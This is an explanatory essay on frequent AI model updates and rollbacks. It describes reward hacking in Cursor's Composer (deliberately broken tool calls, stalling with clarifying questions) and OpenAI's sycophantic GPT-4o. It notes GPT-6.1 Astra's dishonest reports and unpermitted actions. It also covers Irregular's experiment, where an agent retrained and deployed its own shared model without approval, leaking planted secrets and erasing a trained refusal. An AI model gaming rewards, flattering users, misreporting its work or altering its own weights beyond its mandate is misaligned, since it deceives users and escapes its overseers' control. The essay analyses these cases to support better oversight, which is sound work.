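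The first involved tool calls, the structured commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so a broken call never earned a negative reward. Suppose a success scores +1 and a failure −1.

| Composer's chance of success | Average score for a real attempt | Broken call, discarded | Broken call, counted as a failure |
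|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.6 | no score | −1 |
| 30% | −0.4 | no score | −1 |

On the harder task, real attempts lose points on average, so each update makes them less likely. Broken calls lose nothing, so they become more likely instead. Over many updates, Composer began emitting broken calls on tasks that it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. With that change, a real attempt is the better choice whenever it has any chance of success, as the last column shows. Jackson and colleagues do not report how they found the problem.

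The second hack was harder to recognise because the behaviour is often desirable. Composer's reward depended partly on the edits it made, and it could not be penalised for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wants such questions when a request is ambiguous. The habit did not correct itself, because of a quirk in the reward function that Jackson and colleagues do not specify. They write that, left unchecked, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function until the editing rate was stable.

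Jain's simplified reward for Tab is deliberately zero when the model shows nothing, so the model learns to keep quiet when it is unsure. Composer's users have asked for a piece of work, so an agent that avoids risk by doing nothing has failed them. A reward rule that suits one product can therefore cause trouble when a similar rule is used in another.

During simulated training, the Cursor Research Team also saw Composer 2 begin to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments and, separately, to use only the terminal and none of its other tools. The team watches for such behaviour during training and adds rewards to counter it.

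### Whether users expose the hacks

Jackson and colleagues concede that live training carries a greater risk of reward hacking, because the model can exploit every part of the system that turns user behaviour into rewards. But they argue that hacks are also harder to get away with in live training. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users need their problem solved and will react if it isn't, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

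This is partly right. A live user is a check that a simulation lacks, and someone whose agent keeps issuing broken commands is likely to complain or stop using it. But neither of the two disclosed cases shows users reporting a hack. Cursor's data processing discarded the examples with broken tool calls. Cursor's staff found the problem with clarifying questions by tracking a rate over time. Each user saw only a few questions, any of which might have been sensible.

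In a complaint on Cursor's forum, *Composer 2.5 degradation or redirect*, a user suspected that something about the model had changed. The reply asked for the identifier of a specific bad answer and explained that nobody could diagnose a general decline from a single answer. Asking for a specific answer is reasonable when looking for an ordinary fault, but a slow change in behaviour across thousands of sessions would not show up in any one of them.

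Jackson and colleagues also qualify their argument by saying that a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want. Reward hacks happen when it doesn't. The hardest ones to find would be those that users like. The furniture shop's customers would never have reported the generous refunds, and a programmer may be pleased with an edit that silences an error message without fixing the error. To catch this kind of harm, Cursor would need tests that do not depend on the user's reaction.

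### About 1,750 updates a year

One update every five hours comes to 4.8 a day, or about 1,750 a year. This is an upper limit, because Cursor described five hours as the fastest rate and some checkpoints presumably fail the evaluations. Even so, it is too many for anyone to examine properly. If a reviewer spent one hour on each, the work would take roughly a full working year, and about three in four updates would be ready outside the reviewer's 40-hour week.

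Waiting for the reviewer would delay later updates, because each one needs data from the newly deployed checkpoint. With a twelve-hour wait, the cycle would take 17 hours, and Cursor could ship about 1.4 updates a day. Cursor could choose to accept this slower improvement, which is easier to justify for some products than for others.

When Cursor updates at its full rate, a person can approve only the rule that the updates have to pass, much as the head of support did at the furniture shop. The rule needs more care at this speed, because a comparison with the previous version can miss slow drift, which builds up sooner when updates are more frequent. Forty updates would take the shop forty nights but Cursor only about eight days. Jackson and colleagues describe the evaluations as a safeguard against an update that is worse than "the previous one", and do not mention a fixed baseline.

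People could still review the updates that the automatic check stops. If it stopped one harmless update in twenty by chance, that would be about 88 a year, or fewer than two a week, and someone could look closely at each.

Changes to the reward function deserve a human decision even more. Cursor fixed both hacks by changing how it scored the model's behaviour, and each fix influenced every later update. Such changes are much rarer than new checkpoints, and a colleague can usefully read them, unlike a trillion weights. Jackson and colleagues do not say who approved the fixes.

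The cycle may also get longer for technical reasons. In March, users typically responded within an hour of a suggested edit. As agents take on longer tasks, Jackson and colleagues expect people to return only every few hours or less often, and to give clearer feedback on the finished work. Cassano said that Cursor was trying to shorten the cycle while it worked out the right training settings, but would have to lengthen it again later. A longer cycle would leave more time for review with little downside.

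### Which Composer a customer is using

It is unclear which users received these updates. In another forum thread, *Extreme fluctuations in Composer 2 performance*, someone who appears to work for Cursor called it a myth that the company retrains Composer 2 every five hours. They said the checkpoint is static, although request routing and infrastructure can change.

This seems to contradict Cassano, who told Sequoia a couple of weeks after Composer 2's launch that Cursor was shipping a new version every few hours. Both may be correct. Jackson and colleagues wrote of updating "Composer behind Auto", and their test results were for Composer 1.5. Auto is the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for the user, so Cursor could have kept updating the model behind it while leaving Composer 2 unchanged for people who selected it by name, though none of them says so outright. Even if that is what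 happened, a customer who used Auto would not know which checkpoint had written a particular piece of code.

Cursor's changelog records named releases, such as *Composer 2.5*, with prices and benchmark results. Cursor has no known public list of the checkpoints between them. Neither Jackson and colleagues nor Cassano names an approver, mentions a signature or explains how Cursor would restore an earlier checkpoint. ZenML, which makes software for running AI systems, points out in *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale* (2025) that Jain's account of Tab does not discuss versioning or rollback either.

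Cursor could probably keep such a record cheaply. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which provides computing infrastructure for Composer, said in the Sequoia interview that a training step changes only some of the weights. The system therefore sends distant servers a file of the changes, about 20 times smaller than the one-terabyte model, and the servers use it to rebuild an exact copy. Cassano said that Cursor uses the same technology for live updates. If each five-hour update compressed equally well, a year of updates would take up about 88 terabytes. Cursor could also publish the time and digest of each checkpoint without revealing any weights, so a customer who noticed a change in an agent's behavior could check whether its weights had changed at that time.

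Customers have had limited success staying on one version, even a named one. After Cursor released Composer 2.5, a customer tried to set an automation, a task that the agent runs when an event triggers it, to use Composer 2. The page showed the setting as saved, but the automation kept running Composer 2.5. In the thread *Setting model to composer 2 in automations always fall back to composer*, an apparent staff member explained that Cursor had marked Composer 2 as deprecated and that the system silently replaced it with the newer model. They reported the fault internally but had no workaround and no date for a fix. By 8 July 2026 Cursor had removed the documentation pages for Composer 1.5 and Composer 2, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), which tracks changes to those pages.

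### After the sale to SpaceX

SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026 (Bloomberg, *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). When it announced the sale, Cursor (2026) promised stronger and cheaper models trained on SpaceX's computers. The product became Grok Build on 30 November (Engadget, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026). Neither Cursor's announcement nor Engadget's report mentions live training, so it is not publicly known whether the five-hour loop is still running.

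The evidence from Composer 2.5, which predates the sale, is inconclusive. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how Cursor trained that model on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2 and gave it written corrections during training. The article doesn't mention learning from live users, but it could easily have left that out because the live loop begins after a model's release.

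Responsibility for any later updates may also have moved. Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026) reported that Cursor's product and model-development teams had joined SpaceX's AI division. Whoever could stop an update in March may no longer have that authority, and customers would have no way to notice the change because Cursor never named that person.

### The unnamed base model

Composer 2 shows that a vendor can omit a model's origins even when announcing a major release. Cursor launched the model on 19 March 2026, and the press, including SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Cursor launches programming-optimized Composer 2 model* (2026), reported it as Cursor's own. In *Introducing Composer 2* (2026), Cursor credited the improvement to its "first continued pretraining run", which it said had provided a far stronger base for reinforcement learning. Continued pretraining is further general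 training of an existing model, but Cursor did not name that model.

Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On 20 March, after reports of the connection had appeared, Moonshot publicly congratulated Cursor and confirmed this. Its statement, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, added that Cursor had access to the model through Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. So Cursor's omission of the model's origin was not evidence that it had used the weights without permission. Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission a miss, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*.

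Cursor knew where the weights had come from. Its research team had chosen Kimi K2.5 after comparing possible base models on measures including their coding knowledge and their ability to predict Cursor's own code. But Cursor had not disclosed the base model to customers, so a company that had tested Kimi K2.5 and found a weakness had no reason to look for the same weakness in Composer 2.

Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model had gone into the base. That is a fair measure of how much work Cursor added, but it doesn't show which of the original model's behaviors survived in Composer 2, which Cursor made by adjusting Moonshot's weights.

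Cursor has since been more open. Rush named Kimi K2.5 as the base model in *A technical report on Composer 2* and thanked the team behind it, and Cursor named the same base when it announced Composer 2.5. It has not disclosed the data it used for the additional training.

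## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025: withdrawing a version that passed its tests

Cursor has not explained how it would withdraw a bad Composer checkpoint. In April 2025 OpenAI had to publicly withdraw a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version within days of the release.

OpenAI published two accounts of the update. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out on 29 April and attributed the model's sycophancy, or habit of pleasing people at the expense of honesty, to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) found that post thin, but compared the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), published on 2 May, to a good outage postmortem, the report that engineers write after a service fails. In November, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT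 users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) added employees' recollections, drawn from New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former staff.

### What changed in training

GPT-4o's updates were larger and much rarer than Composer's. OpenAI had released five major ones since launching the model in May 2024, all under the same name. For each update, its researchers tested many small changes to the training separately and then combined them in one model. They trained the model first on good example answers written by people or existing models, and then with reinforcement learning, using several reward signals such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer.

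The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to improve memory and bring in fresher data. OpenAI concluded that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Two training changes that look harmless when tested separately can together make a model flattering, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. Suppose also that each change shifts a quarter of the total reward to ratings. With either change alone, the frank answer scores 0.725 and the flattering one 0.6, so training favours frankness. With both, the scores are 0.65 and 0.70, and training favours flattery. The preference flips when ratings make up about 43% of the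 reward. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

### The tests and the decision to launch

OpenAI ran automated tests of each candidate's mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety evaluations mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and a failure there could block a launch. OpenAI also measured hallucinations (invented facts) and deception, but mainly to track progress. In-house experts then talked to the model in what staff called a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test.

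The April candidate generally did well on the automated tests, and the A/B testers liked it. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of this version, known internally as HH, to those of the other finalists and were more likely to return daily. OpenAI did not require a test for sycophancy before launch, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had built such a test in 2022.

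According to OpenAI, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Employees, however, told the reporters that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had found HH too eager to validate users and had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion took place outside the formal tests, but the people deciding on the launch could then have had a more specific warning than OpenAI's post suggests.

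OpenAI says, without naming anyone, that "we" decided to launch the update because of positive signals from users, and that this was the wrong call. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not say who made the final decision. Neither of OpenAI's posts mentions a signature.

The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because OpenAI had trained the model partly on what users liked and then asked users whether they liked it. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* describes a Stanford study, published in *Science* in March 2026, whose 2,400 participants preferred flattering answers. A longer or larger A/B test would therefore probably have made the case for launching look stronger.

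OpenAI was releasing a major update every two or three months, so it could, with little disruption, have spent a week investigating what the experts disliked. Cursor has less room to delay because it needs to deploy each checkpoint to gather data for the next.

### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Users complained straight away. One mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and got a reply that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from its own monitoring and users' reactions that something was wrong.

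Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT's servers send to the model with every conversation. This reduced much of the harm quickly because it changed only text, but the tendency to flatter was still in the weights. On Monday OpenAI started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The first users to get the update therefore had it for about five days. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

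The version OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, still had the sycophancy problem. It dated from late March, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, had already described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. An older checkpoint might have flattered users less, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

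The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT that year. The cases span several months and versions, so they cannot show how much harm GG did. They suggest that choosing which version to restore is itself a safety decision, and OpenAI made that choice in a hurry. In August 2025, the company replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating.

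### What OpenAI promised, and its launches since

In its second post, OpenAI promised to approve the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch. Hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems could now block a release, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

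On 6 June 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company rolled back a version of another model, o4-mini, after automated monitoring tools detected a rise in content flags. OpenAI had deployed that version less than a week earlier to adjust the length of the model's answers. In the notes, it does not say what kind of content was involved.

Written reports on updates improved more slowly. OpenAI updated GPT-5 on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress, but did not publish the safety results until 27 October, in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) was published on 7 October 2026, the day GPT-6 Luna reached ChatGPT's free users, and reported results on hallucination, mental health, deceiving users and obeying restrictions. Some smaller changes got very little explanation. The release note for a March 2026 update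 to GPT-5.3 Instant is one sentence on improved tone and lists no limitations. None of the release notes from June 2025 to August 2026 mentions an early test by volunteers.

The best evidence that a model's behaviour can now block its launch is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays the Wall Street Journal's report that the model had got worse, in that it was not always honest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. This single decision concerned OpenAI's most advanced line of models, so it is weak evidence of how the company would treat a milder fault in a smaller update.

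In November OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). In the system card, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. It may well have been less severe, but a reader can't tell without knowing how severe a fault must be for OpenAI to stop a release.

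Reducing flattery has also had drawbacks. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna to give shorter, less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the old one on all six of OpenAI's measures, although fewer than the model from August. Its score fell from 27.2 to 22.8 on the hard version of OpenAI's health test and from 51.73 to 48.68 on mental health. The standard error, a measure of chance variation, was about 0.97 for the newer mental health score. If the older score was equally uncertain, the drop is a little over twice what chance would typically produce.

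OpenAI disclosed these losses and released the update anyway. The disclosure is progress, since in April 2025 users learned of the fault by encountering it themselves. But the note announcing the change included no comparison showing how much flattery had fallen, so nobody outside the company could judge whether the reduction justified the losses.

### How a vendor puts old weights back

To put an old checkpoint back into service, a vendor has to load it onto servers and send users' requests to it.

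Requests reach a model through a name, which can be a dated snapshot or an alias. A dated snapshot, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 in OpenAI's API, always refers to the same weights. The vendor can point an alias at different weights whenever it likes. For example, requests for gpt-5.6 go to gpt-5.6-sol, according to maxrave.dev's *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT as GPT-5.6 Luna access expands*. Developers who use an alias get updates and rollbacks automatically, while those who use a snapshot avoid surprise updates but have to switch by hand when a better version arrives.

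In ChatGPT, "GPT-4o" worked like an alias, and users could not choose to stay on the version from before the April update. One name can also cover two versions at once. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, the new tuning applied only to ChatGPT's Chat, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026). Someone who complains about "GPT-5.6 Sol" has therefore not identified the weights they used. A log has to record the digest or snapshot name behind each answer, because the alias may point to different weights by the time anyone investigates.

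OpenAI says its rollback took a day because it had to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. Large models take up the memory of many machines, and a vendor that reloaded them all at once could not answer users in the meantime. If it replaced 5% of its machines at a time and needed a little over an hour to load, check and reconnect each group, the change would take 20 rounds, or about a day. It could switch back much faster by keeping the old version running on spare machines, but that ties up expensive hardware, which vendors usually want back. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* reports that OpenAI generally retires models that are two generations old to free computing capacity.

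The vendor can also introduce a new version in stages, for example to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, with a pause after each stage. If a fault appears early, fewer people encounter it, and the vendor can go back quickly because most machines still run the old version. But staging helps only if someone measures the right thing during the pauses. OpenAI's A/B test was a small first stage, and the company went ahead with the release because of the test's results.

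The old weights also have to work with the current harness. If the vendor has since changed the system prompt, the tools or the format of stored memories, the restored model may behave differently than it did before. A useful checkpoint therefore comes with a copy of the settings it ran with.

### What old weights leave in place

The April 2025 version of GPT-4o mostly produced text, but an agent also takes actions, and withdrawing an update doesn't undo them. When the furniture shop withdraws adapter 42, the refunds the agent has already issued stay paid. Someone has to review the agent's actions, find those it took while running adapter 42 or its successors, and decide which to correct. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, which is one reason to sort an agent's actions and updates by how easily people can undo them.

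People may also have acted on the model's advice. One user wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. Restoring GG changed the answers later users would get, but this user had no reason to revisit the decision unless they heard about the rollback and connected it with their own conversation. Flattering answers left participants in the Stanford study more convinced that they were right, so people who got the worst advice may be the least inclined to check it. OpenAI could have told users which of their answers came from the withdrawn version, but neither post mentions doing so.

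Conversations also remain after a model is rolled back. A model reads the earlier conversation before it replies, so if a user reopened a chat from that weekend, the restored model would have had several pages of flattery to continue from. Saved memories carry the effect into new chats. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, although it has no evidence that memory does so broadly. Tallam's agent, whose memories were still in place, likewise kept most of its changed behaviour after the revert.

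Memory matters more in newer versions. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, draws more actively on past chats and saved files, shows users what it used, and lets them correct or delete it. These controls help users who spot an error, but they help less when a note calls the user's business plan brilliant, because the user may be happy to keep it.

The effects of a bad version are hardest to undo in later models that learned from its output. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case, in which the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT. The cause was a reward signal for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, which gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. Nerdy accounted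 for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin".

During training, the habit also grew in answers without the Nerdy instructions, at nearly the same relative rate. OpenAI reused model-written answers as examples for supervised training, which could spread the habit further, and later found many mentions of goblins in the examples for GPT-5.5. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning goblins to its coding agent's prompt.

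Returning to the model from before GPT-5.1 would not have cleaned that training data. OpenAI could search for the word "goblin", which isn't possible with flattery, but it still had to check whether each mention of a frog was legitimate.

### Fourteen versions later

All this gets harder when updates are frequent. Suppose a vendor ships a new checkpoint every five hours, as Cursor did, and trains each one on users' sessions with the one before. Version 0 is sound, but version 1, shipped at noon on Monday, is the first trained with a new reward signal that favours flattery. By the time somebody notices the fault at noon on Thursday, 72 hours later, the vendor has shipped another 14 versions, and version 15 is in service.

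Only version 1 learned from sessions with a sound model, although the new signal scored those sessions badly. The 14 later versions each learned from sessions with a faulty model. The faulty models also affected users' messages in those sessions, because someone who is told that an idea is brilliant asks different questions next. The vendor should pause the training first, since version 16 is due at three o'clock that afternoon.

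The vendor can then return to version 0. That stops the flattery within about a day, or sooner if the vendor has spare machines, but it also discards anything useful the 15 later versions learned. The vendor has to know that version 0 is the right one. If it kept every checkpoint and now has a test for flattery, it can test version 8 first, then version 4 or 12 depending on the result, and so on. Four tests are enough to find the first faulty version if the fault persisted once it appeared. If flattery grew a little with each update, there may be no clear first faulty version, and someone has to decide how much is acceptable.

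The alternative is to retrain from version 0 without the tainted data, but a loop like this one leaves hardly any clean data. The vendor can rescore the last sessions collected with version 0, using a corrected reward, and make one update from them. It can't filter the later sessions and use the rest because, as with Cursor's Tab, this kind of training needs data from the model being updated. It has to deploy a sound model and collect new sessions from users, and at five hours each, 14 more updates take 70 hours. So even to retrain, the vendor first has to return to version 0.

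The furniture shop has more choice because it trains on saved conversations, which don't have to come from the latest adapter. It could drop every conversation about refunds and train on the rest. But the goblins spread beyond the setting that rewarded them, so adapter 42's generosity with refunds may also have affected its answers about deliveries. Dropping all three days of conversations is safer but loses more training data.

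| | Return to version 0 | Retrain from version 0 without tainted data |
|---|---|---|
| Useful learning since Monday | Lost | Partly recovered, after more training |
| Main risk | Version 0 already had a milder form of the fault, as GG did | Some tainted examples get through, or the new model has a fault of its own |
| Testing | Can draw on results and experience from its time in service | Has to pass every check as a new model |
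| Records needed | The checkpoint and its digest, the matching prompt and tool settings, the hours it was in service, its test results | All of these, plus the version behind each training example, the examples used in each update, the reward rules in force, and the training code and settings |

The vendor also needs to track derived data. If a faulty version wrote a summary, a practice task or a stored memory, a later training job could use it with no record of its source. Detailed records helped OpenAI's goblin investigation. Its researchers could retrieve answers from training, compare those with and without the creatures, and see that the Nerdy reward scored the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets they examined.

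To retrain selectively, a vendor has to keep the conversations it trained on for as long as it might need to remove some of them, though users may reasonably want them deleted sooner. A vendor that deletes them after each update can still keep the digest, hours in service and test results of every version. It can then return to an earlier version, but it can't preserve an update's good changes while removing the bad ones.

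## Irregular's experiment: an agent that retrained the model it runs on

In the cases so far, people had decided to retrain a model, even if nobody looked at each result. In an experiment by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, no person made that decision. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, which Irregular published on 16 September 2026, describes a coding agent with the routine job of fixing an application's wrong answers. The agent fine-tuned the open-weight model behind the application and deployed the new version. Because the agent ran on the same model, its own later sessions would also use the new weights.

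Irregular calls this agentic self-modification, where an agent changes the deployed model without being explicitly told to train, update weights or deploy a new model. The furniture shop's nightly job doesn't count because the shop built it to train adapters. Neither do research systems designed to retrain themselves. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), for example, Adam Zweiger and colleagues had a model write its own training examples and sometimes choose the training settings, and each round left a lasting change in its weights.

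### One model in two roles

Irregular hosted the model itself. One copy ran the coding agent and another ran the application, both loaded from the same checkpoint. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* identifies the model as a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Organisations that host their own models, to save money or keep control of their data, may well use one capable model for several jobs.

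The application translated plain-language requests into kelp, a query language that Irregular invented for the experiment. A request to add a column containing the rating minus 1.09, for example, should produce:

`kelp.alter(table='rows').derive(rating_new=rating - 1.09)`

Kelp could not have been in the model's original training data, and before the repair the application scored 0% on test queries that Irregular had held back. Any correct answers afterward would therefore have to come from the repair.

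Irregular told the agent that users kept getting wrong answers to kelp queries and asked it to make sure the application handled them. Irregular also told the agent that it had "full shell access", meaning it could run any command its account allowed, but did not mention training, weights or deployment. The agent could reach the application's code, local evaluation tools, training utilities, the model's weights and the means of deploying a new model.

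With that access, an agent could attempt the repair by adding a description of kelp and some worked examples to the application's instructions, or by writing code that checked each answer against kelp's grammar and prompted the model again if the check failed. Anyone could read and undo these changes, and they would affect only the application. Irregular's agent instead identified the shared model as the source of the problem and fine-tuned it. The diagnosis was reasonable because the model hadn't learned kelp, and fine-tuning is a normal way to teach a model something new. But fine-tuning the shared model also affected every other program that loaded the checkpoint.

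The agent proposed the update by choosing the training data and running the training job, then deployed the new model without any person's approval. Irregular had asked for better kelp queries in one application, and someone who asks for that has not agreed to a different coding agent, even if the request leaves the method open and comes with full access to the tools. A human engineer who found that the fix meant replacing a model other people relied on would normally ask them first. This went wrong without the agent disobeying anyone, because nobody had said whether it could change the model.

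### When agents proposed training

Whether an agent chose to change the model depended strongly on its capabilities and surroundings. Irregular found that agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when there was a clear fix in the application's code. Some of the effect of access is unsurprising, because a training script in the working folder suggests fine-tuning. But capable models also proposed it when nothing in the task or code repository suggested it.

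The agents were less reliable at completing the update, which requires six steps: writing training examples in the right format, choosing settings that fit the available memory, running the training, saving the result in a form the server can read, pointing the server at it and restarting the service. At a hypothetical success rate of 90% per step, an agent would complete about 53% of its attempts. At 98%, it would complete about 89%. A modest improvement in skill could therefore turn many failed updates into finished ones, so an operator can't count on agents that propose training and fail at it to keep failing. A failed attempt can also do damage, for instance if the agent overwrites the shared checkpoint with a broken model.

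Because a clear fix in the code makes an agent less likely to retrain its model, operators can take the simple precaution of documenting how to correct the application and keeping its instructions and examples easy to find. However, an agent that still decides to train has the same access as before.

### Private data in the weights

Irregular also tested whether an update could carry private information into the model. According to TechRadar, Irregular planted six invented values in the fine-tuning data: an API key (a password that one program uses to access another), an email address, a home address and three other unique strings. After the agent's update, the model could reproduce the key and both addresses without access to the original data.

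Six values are too few to estimate how often this happens. If they were independent trials, three out of six would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%. But even one leaked key may be enough to cause trouble for an operator.

Training on private data changes who can see it. Suppose the furniture shop's support staff can read its conversation log, which contains delivery addresses, but its customers can't. If a coding agent trains the shop's model on that log and deploys the result, a stranger might be able to get someone else's address from the customer-service agent. Even if the shop deleted the original conversation, the address might still be in the weights. To be sure of removing it, the shop would have to return to a checkpoint from before the agent trained on the log.

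An operator can test an update with Irregular's method by planting invented values in its own training data and asking the finished model for them. If the model produces one, the operator should reject the update. If it produces none, the evidence is weaker, because the same training process would have passed if Irregular had planted only the three strings that the model did not reproduce.

### A refusal that disappeared

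For the second follow-up, Irregular trained the shared model to refuse questions about a set of fictional names, then gave the agent another maintenance task. After the agent's update, the model no longer refused these questions. Irregular notes that in both this case and the private values case, the changed behaviour affected every service and coding agent that used the shared model.

The subject was harmless, so the result doesn't show that an agent would remove a safeguard against, say, writing malware. But the weights don't record which refusals are deliberate, so an agent trying to improve an application's answers may treat a deliberate refusal as a fault. Operators can guard against this by keeping a written list of the refusals they want and testing each one after every update.

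It is also unclear how much the agent did by itself. TechRadar quotes Irregular's expectation that agents in real use will "discover and carry out similar workarounds without human assistance", which suggests that people helped to some extent in the experiment. If they did, this follow-up is weaker evidence of what an agent would do unprompted than the kelp task is. It is still good evidence that one repair can remove a trained restriction. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, refusals weakened as a side effect of training on unrelated tasks.

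### Permission to train and permission to deploy

Irregular argues that training and deploying a model may each be legitimate engineering work, but together they can produce lasting changes that nobody separately authorised. At the furniture shop, an analyst with permission to train can make as many adapters as she likes. An adapter doesn't affect customers until someone loads it, so making a bad one wastes only computing time. A release engineer with permission to deploy can change what customers see, but he works with files that other people have made and tested.

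The shop can safely let the analyst experiment because someone else will check her work, and it can safely let the engineer release files because someone else has already checked them. If one account has both permissions, it can release files that no one else has checked.

| The account may | What it can do alone | What still protects the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Train | Make candidate models | Someone else has to deploy them and can test them first |
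| Deploy | Put existing models into service | Someone else made them and can explain how |
| Train and deploy | Put a model into service that nobody else has seen | Only a separate check that can block the release |

By default, Microsoft's fine-tuning service requires a higher role to deploy a model than to train one. On an operator's own servers, an agent can get both permissions by accident. If a developer who holds both starts a coding agent under her own account, the agent has them too. The permissions didn't need to be separated while she was the only one using the account, because she would have spoken to her colleagues before replacing a model they all used.

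The private-data test involved a third permission, to read data. The agent was allowed to read the planted values for its work, but the application's users were not. Once the agent had trained on the values and deployed the resulting model, that model could reveal them to users. An operator therefore has to consider what data an account can read, as well as whether it can train and deploy models.

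Permission to deploy also covers more than access to the official release command. If the shop's server reads a settings file that names adapter 41, anyone who can change that line to 42 and restart the server can deploy an adapter. So can anyone who can overwrite the file that the server loads. Removing the agent's access to the release command therefore doesn't separate the permissions if the agent can still change these files.

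An instruction such as "do not replace the model" is still worth including, because Irregular's prompt left open whether the agent was allowed to do so. But it works only if the agent interprets and follows it as intended, whereas a server can refuse a command from an unauthorised account regardless of why the agent sent it. A server that checks signatures when it loads a model would also reject the agent's version, as long as the agent couldn't use the signing key.

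### Changing weights without training

Removing the training tools would make an unwanted update less likely but not impossible. In November 2026, two groups reported that language models had improved a model by editing its weights directly.

A group led by Rikiya Takehi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used GPT-6 Astra to edit a much smaller model. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that Astra changed 0.016% of the smaller model's weights and raised that model's score on a 500-problem mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* describes the edit as a fix for a known bug and reports that the models Astra worked on were thousands of times smaller than Astra. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who was not involved, told Hindustan Times that Astra probably had this ability only because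 it had been trained on earlier experiments in which people did the same thing.

The other group, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors at six American universities, gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights. In each session, the model received graded answers to practice mathematics problems and a Python workspace in which it could not use training tools. It could check an edit with at most 20 trial runs of itself, then either submitted or withdrew the edit. In eight reported sessions of one version of the experiment, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems that the model had not seen. Another gained 4.0 points, and the third gained 0.5, which was not statistically significant.

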